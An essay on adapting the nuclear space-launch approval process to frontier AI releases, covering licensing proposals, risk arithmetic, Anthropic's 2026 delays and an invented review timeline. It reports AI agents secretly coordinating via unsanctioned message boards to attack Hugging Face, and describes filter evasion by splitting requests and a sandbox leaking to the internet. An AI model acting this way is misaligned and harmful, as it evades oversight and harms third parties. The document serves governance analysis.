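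The administration's best defence is that it may have faced a real emergency. Taking comments for 45 days would be unreasonable while a released model was helping criminals break into banks, and publishing the details could have made things worse. That could justify acting first on 12 June. It is a much weaker reason for keeping the general framework secret in October, as Conner described, when there was time to remove the sensitive parts and publish the rest. NASA also claimed that it could not wait for comments on its new environmental rules, but it published the rules and its reasons, so opponents could read both and object.

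## A launch-style procedure for a model release

Nobody seems to have proposed using the space nuclear launch procedure for AI models. Many people want governments to approve powerful models before release, but they mostly use aircraft, medicines or nuclear power plants as their example. A launch-style procedure would face the same objections as those proposals, plus some difficulties because software differs from a rocket.

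### The nearest proposals

The closest anyone has come to this procedure is a brief comparison in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025). The paper suggests that regulators might one day approve large training runs in advance, as they already do for rocket launches and certain risky biological experiments, and then decide separately whether to authorise the release. If independent tests did not show that the model was acceptably safe, regulators could ask for more tests, better safeguards or further training. The paper refers to rocket launches in general, not to launches carrying nuclear material.

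*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a more detailed procedure, adapted from how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new aircraft. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would follow a model through five phases, from the first ideas to its use after release. The developer could not start a new phase until the agency had approved a document or an action. For large projects, a board of independent experts and officials would make these decisions. The proposal also mentions the FAA's limit on expected casualties from a rocket launch, but treats such a limit as too precise for AI.

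Two leading developers published plans in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules like those for aircraft. A qualified third party would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only over these dangers, with protections against political favouritism. A companion framework from Anthropic (2026) adds public investment to make cyber and biological attacks harder to carry out.

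OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* would also require testing before release, by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. An understaffed CAISI would therefore have little effect.

Other plans rely more on continuous supervision. The advocacy group ARI (2026) wants binding federal standards for each developer's safety framework, with government examiners to check them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes sorting models into published hazard levels, as the Energy Department does with nuclear facilities, and putting independent examiners inside the companies. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), published on the law and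 policy site Just Security, argues that it is possible to constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and audit. Another Just Security article suggests licensing large training runs and letting regulators pause deployments when a model's abilities cross a preset threshold.

The plans differ most on whether the government could stop a release and how early it would get involved. An older proposal in Lawfare would require separate licences for the data centre, the training and the deployment, partly because someone could steal a model before its developer applied to release it.

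### The case against licensing

The most common objection is that approval would be slow. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that government approval has held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI. Opponents can also cite Amodei's June essay, which says a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulators. Amodei wants drug approval to be faster, but he wants more regulation of AI.

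The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) argues that even an informal system leaves companies unsure how much influence the government has over releases. It would prefer that CAISI act as a technical partner to the industry. Licensing could also favour established companies, because small ones have fewer people to write the documents. *Certified Safe* accepts this and mentions subsidies as a possible remedy.

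A deeper problem is that nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. *Taking control* (2023) proposed banning AI development above a compute threshold unless the developer had positive evidence of safety, and pointed to nuclear power, where regulators set numerical risk limits. Because AI experts do not know how to produce such evidence, as the paper acknowledged, a strict rule of this kind would in practice be a ban. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says release decisions are hard to justify because their later effects are uncertain and there are many ways to release a model.

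If proof is impossible, officials have to use their judgement. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, writes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the state of risk assessment makes contested judgement calls unavoidable. Lifland still wants the government to have the power to block releases, because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

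The main alternatives to licensing have weaknesses too. One is to regulate how people use AI, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that this can burden developers just as much by deterring their customers. Another is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Amodei supports liability but says it is not enough alone, in passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and Mowshowitz agrees. A company worth $500 billion cannot pay for a $5 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to avoid one.

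Some critics of the government's approach in 2026 also accept that it had a real problem to solve. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written by someone who had worked on the administration's AI strategy, criticised the administration's actions but called the fears of catastrophe legitimate.

The objection about proof seems the hardest to answer. A workable system could partly avoid it by refusing a release only when reviewers find a specific problem, such as a safeguard that fails under attack. But it would also allow the release of models with dangers that nobody knows how to test for.

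### A launch ends, but a model stays in use

About 95 percent of the calculated risk from Mars 2020 fell within less than a minute. A model's risk lasts as long as people use it, and may grow as they connect it to more tools. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a serious incident in its first month, and that the chance grows by 10 percent a month. Over 18 months, the total is

$$1-\prod_{t=0}^{17}\left(1-0.001\times 1.1^{t}\right)\approx 4.5\%$$

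A review of only the first month would count a risk of 0.1 percent. These numbers are invented, but whenever risk continues after release, the developer has an advantage that a launch team lacks. If the developer notices trouble in the second month, it can restrict the model and avoid most of the risk from the remaining sixteen months.

Approval therefore has to include conditions that apply after release and a way to handle updates. The campaign group ControlAI proposes automatic approval for new applications that are substantially similar to ones the government has already licensed and are not significantly more capable. That would save a lot of work, although somebody would still have to test whether the capability gain is significant. ARI would require companies to disclose material changes within four business days.

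### The harm has no obvious ceiling

Perseverance's generator held 59,000 curies, so no accident could release more than that. Analysts could disagree about the probability of a release while knowing that the worst case was limited. A model's weights contain no comparable quantity to measure, and the only certain upper limit on the deaths a model could cause is the world's population.

This can make an expected number of deaths almost meaningless. Suppose a model has a chance *c* of causing at least one death, and that each tenfold increase in the death toll is only about three times less likely. The chance of at least *x* deaths is then $c/\sqrt{x}$. If the analysts leave out anything worse than *M* deaths, their estimate is

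$$E\approx\int_0^1 c\,dx+\int_1^M\frac{c}{\sqrt{x}}\,dx\approx 2c\sqrt{M}$$

Raising *M* from 1,000 to 8 billion multiplies the estimate by about 2,800. The estimate therefore depends mainly on the upper limit the analysts choose, and they have the least evidence about the largest events.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes the extreme version, in which even a negligible chance of human extinction makes the severity look infinite. The paper suggests a principle from British safety regulation, that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Nobody can say how big the risk is, so the principle instead has engineers ask what else could reduce it and at what cost, which they can often answer. Some difficulty remains, because almost any cost looks reasonable if the harm is infinite, but a reviewer can still ask why a developer left out a cheap safeguard that its competitors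 use.

### Criminals adapt

People who misuse a model, unlike the wind acting on a plutonium capsule, look for the weakest safeguard and can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past a filter, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. They may then publish the method, after which everyone else needs only one attempt.

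So the chance of misuse can change over time, and measuring it once isn't enough. Reviewers have to attack the safeguards before release, and the developer has to keep looking for new attacks afterwards. Safeguard test results should probably expire after a set date.

### Many more cases and much less time

Plutonium missions have usually been years apart. In 2024, *Certified Safe* assumed that developers would release a new generation of models every one to two years, a pace that already looks slow. Reviewers could easily face 24 major models a year, not counting small updates.

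They would also have very little money for each model. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls it too small for systematic testing. That is about $625,000 for each of 24 models, compared with roughly $40 million for a launch review under the old rules. AI testers can automate much of their work, but it would be hard to make up for a 64-fold difference in funding that way.

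The practice would help, especially if reviewers compared their predictions with what happened after each release.

### A company instead of an agency

Unlike an AI developer, NASA loses no customers to a rival if it waits six months. The main legal worry about government sponsors is that their dangerous projects face little legal review. Johnson (2016) gives NASA's plutonium flights and a physics experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory as examples. A government regulator of AI would be judging someone else's project, as the Secretary of Transportation does with private launches.

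A presidential memorandum was enough for most launches because the president was instructing the government's own agencies. A launch-style procedure for AI would need an act of Congress that applied to every developer above the threshold, because a company can sue, and a careful company loses business if only it has to wait.

### Use inside the company

Launch analysts start counting risk when technicians install the generator. A model can also cause harm before its release, because its developer's staff use it to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. The model often has more access and fewer safeguards in this internal work than when customers use it.

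An approval that applies only at release would miss incidents that don't depend on release. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes an incident in which hundreds of isolated OpenAI agents used unsanctioned message boards to coordinate a large attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Permission to sell a model to the public would have been irrelevant to that attack, whichever model the agents were running.

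By November 2026 Amodei had extended the June proposal to cover internal use. In a passage Lifland quotes, he says the government should be able to block training and internal deployment as well as commercial releases, through a well-defined process that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". *Certified Safe* warns that enforcement would be difficult, since a company could use a model covertly or deploy a different model from the one regulators had approved. People working inside the company would be much more likely to notice either than an office that receives its reports.

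### Anthropic's delays in November 2026

Anthropic made two decisions in late 2026 that resemble an approval procedure, except that nobody has the role of approver. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents them as first steps towards a law. Amodei thinks stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down enough to build AI safely.

Anthropic delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary and had also paused model launches.

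This timing makes sense because better security is most useful if it is in place before there are weights to steal, and a developer can more easily change a training plan than a finished model. The launch review board gets involved at the concept stage for much the same reason.

Anthropic's second decision was to experiment with a waiting period. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research to make future models more capable. This is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, where AI models build better successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen.

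Lifland's group used a forecasting model to estimate how much time these measures would gain before the full automation of AI research and before the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model improvement | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

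The six-week training delay is forecast to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is probably small because research continues during the delay, so the company can start the training run in January with better methods. By contrast, a waiting period affects research directly and applies again to every new model. All these estimates are medians of wide ranges.

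The delay was only partly meant to buy time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to stop someone from stealing the weights, the delay could be worthwhile even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it does. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of training and would be using its computers for something else anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause. After an earlier slowdown at Anthropic, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions. A launch-style procedure would require Anthropic to write down in advance what security and alignment the model needs before training starts, and to have someone else check.

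### Published weights

Anthropic was able to comply with the June 2026 export controls by switching off two models because it had not published their weights. It disabled them for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Nobody can recall published weights, so approval at release is the last chance to prevent harm and deserves more time than approval for a hosted model. Reviewers should also assume that users will remove the model's safeguards, and test a version that has none.

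A developer could offer the model on its own computers for several months before publishing the weights. During that time, the developer would see what people try to do with it, and software companies could repair the flaws the model finds in their products. The developer would learn less about what the model could do after a criminal trained it further. Any American rule also has limited reach, because a foreign developer may publish an equally capable model.

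### An imaginary release

The company, licensing office, dates and results in this example are invented. Tamarind, an AI developer, wants to release a model that is very good at programming. Congress has set up a licensing office with a permanent review team, and a few of its assessors work inside each large developer. Day 0 is the day training ends.

| Day | Document | Who decides | Grounds for refusal |
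|---|---|---|---|
| −120 | Training plan, with security for the weights and tests to run during training | Licensing office, within 14 days | Security too weak for the expected abilities; no plan to test the model before staff use it |
| 5 | Internal-use report, listing the tools and access the model will have | Tamarind's safety chief; on-site assessors can ask the office to stop it | The model can leave its test environment; nobody is monitoring what it does |
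| 15 | Safety analysis, comparing several ways to release the model with not releasing it | Licensing office checks that it is complete, within 3 days | A missing test or scenario |
| 45 | Review report, with any dissent | Nobody yet; the review team advises | None |
| 55 | Written decision on a hosted release, with reasons | Head of the office, or a cabinet secretary if a serious danger remains | A specific route to severe harm that the safeguards do not block |
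| From 56 | Monitoring reports, and notice of material changes | Head of the office can restrict or suspend the model | Serious misuse; a change outside the approved conditions |
| 250 | Application to publish the weights | Cabinet secretary, within 60 days | Severe danger once users remove the safeguards |

The office finds that the training plan would let 900 employees copy the weights. Tamarind cuts the number to 40 and starts training. On day 5, an assessor discovers that the supposedly isolated test environment can reach the internet through a software update server. The fix takes two days. Staff then begin using the model for ordinary work, but may not use it for research on more capable models until day 60.

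The safety analysis describes the main ways the model could do harm. It gives rough ranges for their likelihood, mostly to compare a hosted release with a release to selected partners. In Tamarind's own tests, the filter stopped 97 of 100 requests for help with cyberattacks. The reviewers spend most of their 30 days running their own tests. When they split each request into small, harmless-looking pieces, the filter stops only 60 of the 100.

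The finding is specific, so Tamarind knows what to fix. A week later, the filter stops 95 of the split requests, and the reviewers recommend approval. One reviewer dissents because the improved filter has had so little testing. The head of the office approves a hosted release on day 55 and publishes a reply to the dissent. The conditions limit how long the model can work without a person checking it.

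Software companies and banks get access on day 56 so they can find and repair flaws in their own systems. The public gets the model on day 70. On day 95, monitoring shows that several users have found a way around the filter. Tamarind switches off the affected feature for two days, fixes the filter and tells the office afterwards.

On day 130, Tamarind wants to give the model control of a web browser. The weights are the same, but browser control is outside the approved conditions, so the reviewers spend five days on the new risks and reuse the rest of the analysis.

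When Tamarind applies to publish the weights, the reviewers remove the safeguards with a few days of further training. The model will then plan and carry out attacks on hospital networks with little help. The cabinet secretary refuses the application. Tamarind can appeal, and apply again when hospitals are better protected or similar models are already available.

The example needs a rule for missed deadlines. If the office misses the deadline for a hosted model, the release could go ahead under the reviewers' proposed conditions, since the office can still suspend it. A missed deadline should not lead to automatic publication of weights, because nobody could reverse the release. The office would have to ask a court for more time, so that an official could not block publication indefinitely by doing nothing.

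### What survives and what needs monitoring

This example keeps much of the launch approval process. The developer writes a safety analysis, people without a stake in the release examine it, and a named official decides in writing. The reviewers do much of their own testing, as the old launch panels did.

The single decision becomes three: whether to train the model, whether to release it as a hosted service, and whether to publish its weights. The public no longer comments on each case. The office could instead invite comments once a year on its general standards, such as what counts as adequate security, without revealing details of an unreleased model.

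Continuous monitoring covers what changes after release, including attacks on the safeguards, new uses and the model's behaviour with new tools. It also covers use inside the company, where there may be no single moment when use becomes dangerous. Monitoring is a poor substitute for approval when the harm would be fast or irreversible. If a model helps someone make a pathogen, finding the conversation a week later may be too late. If the weights are published, the developer may not be able to monitor use at all.

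### What the delay costs

Tamarind's customers get the model 70 days after training ends. The company would have needed some of that time anyway to test the model and build its filters. If it could otherwise have released the model after 35 days, the procedure adds 35 days.

The wait is the same for every model, so if work on the next one continues in the meantime, each Tamarind release comes 35 days later but the time between releases doesn't change. American rivals wait just as long, so Tamarind loses ground mainly to foreign developers. Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and 35 days is roughly 10 to 20 percent of that lead.

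A delay sets a company back much more if its rivals don't also wait. If its nearest American rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up about half of the company's lead, which is why Amodei calls Anthropic's delay "very substantial". OpenAI expects competition to become fiercer as AI speeds up AI research, which would make voluntary delays harder to sustain.

Delaying a safer model also causes harm. Suppose Tamarind's old model is involved in 30 serious cases of misuse a month, and the new one, with better filters, would be involved in 20. Keeping the old model in service for another 35 days would lead to about 12 extra cases. The review would still be worthwhile if its improvements prevented 5 cases a month for a year, or 60 in total. But if the reviewers usually find nothing, the delay makes people slightly less safe. For the same reason, a developer should be able to tighten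 a safeguard immediately and report it later, as Tamarind did on day 95.

Lifland would consider a thirty-day delay far too short for the most serious danger. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risks of superintelligent AI very small, and that this would probably require an international agreement because the United States is not that many years ahead of China. In thirty days, reviewers can find a failing filter or a hole in a test environment, but they can't solve a problem that takes years of research.
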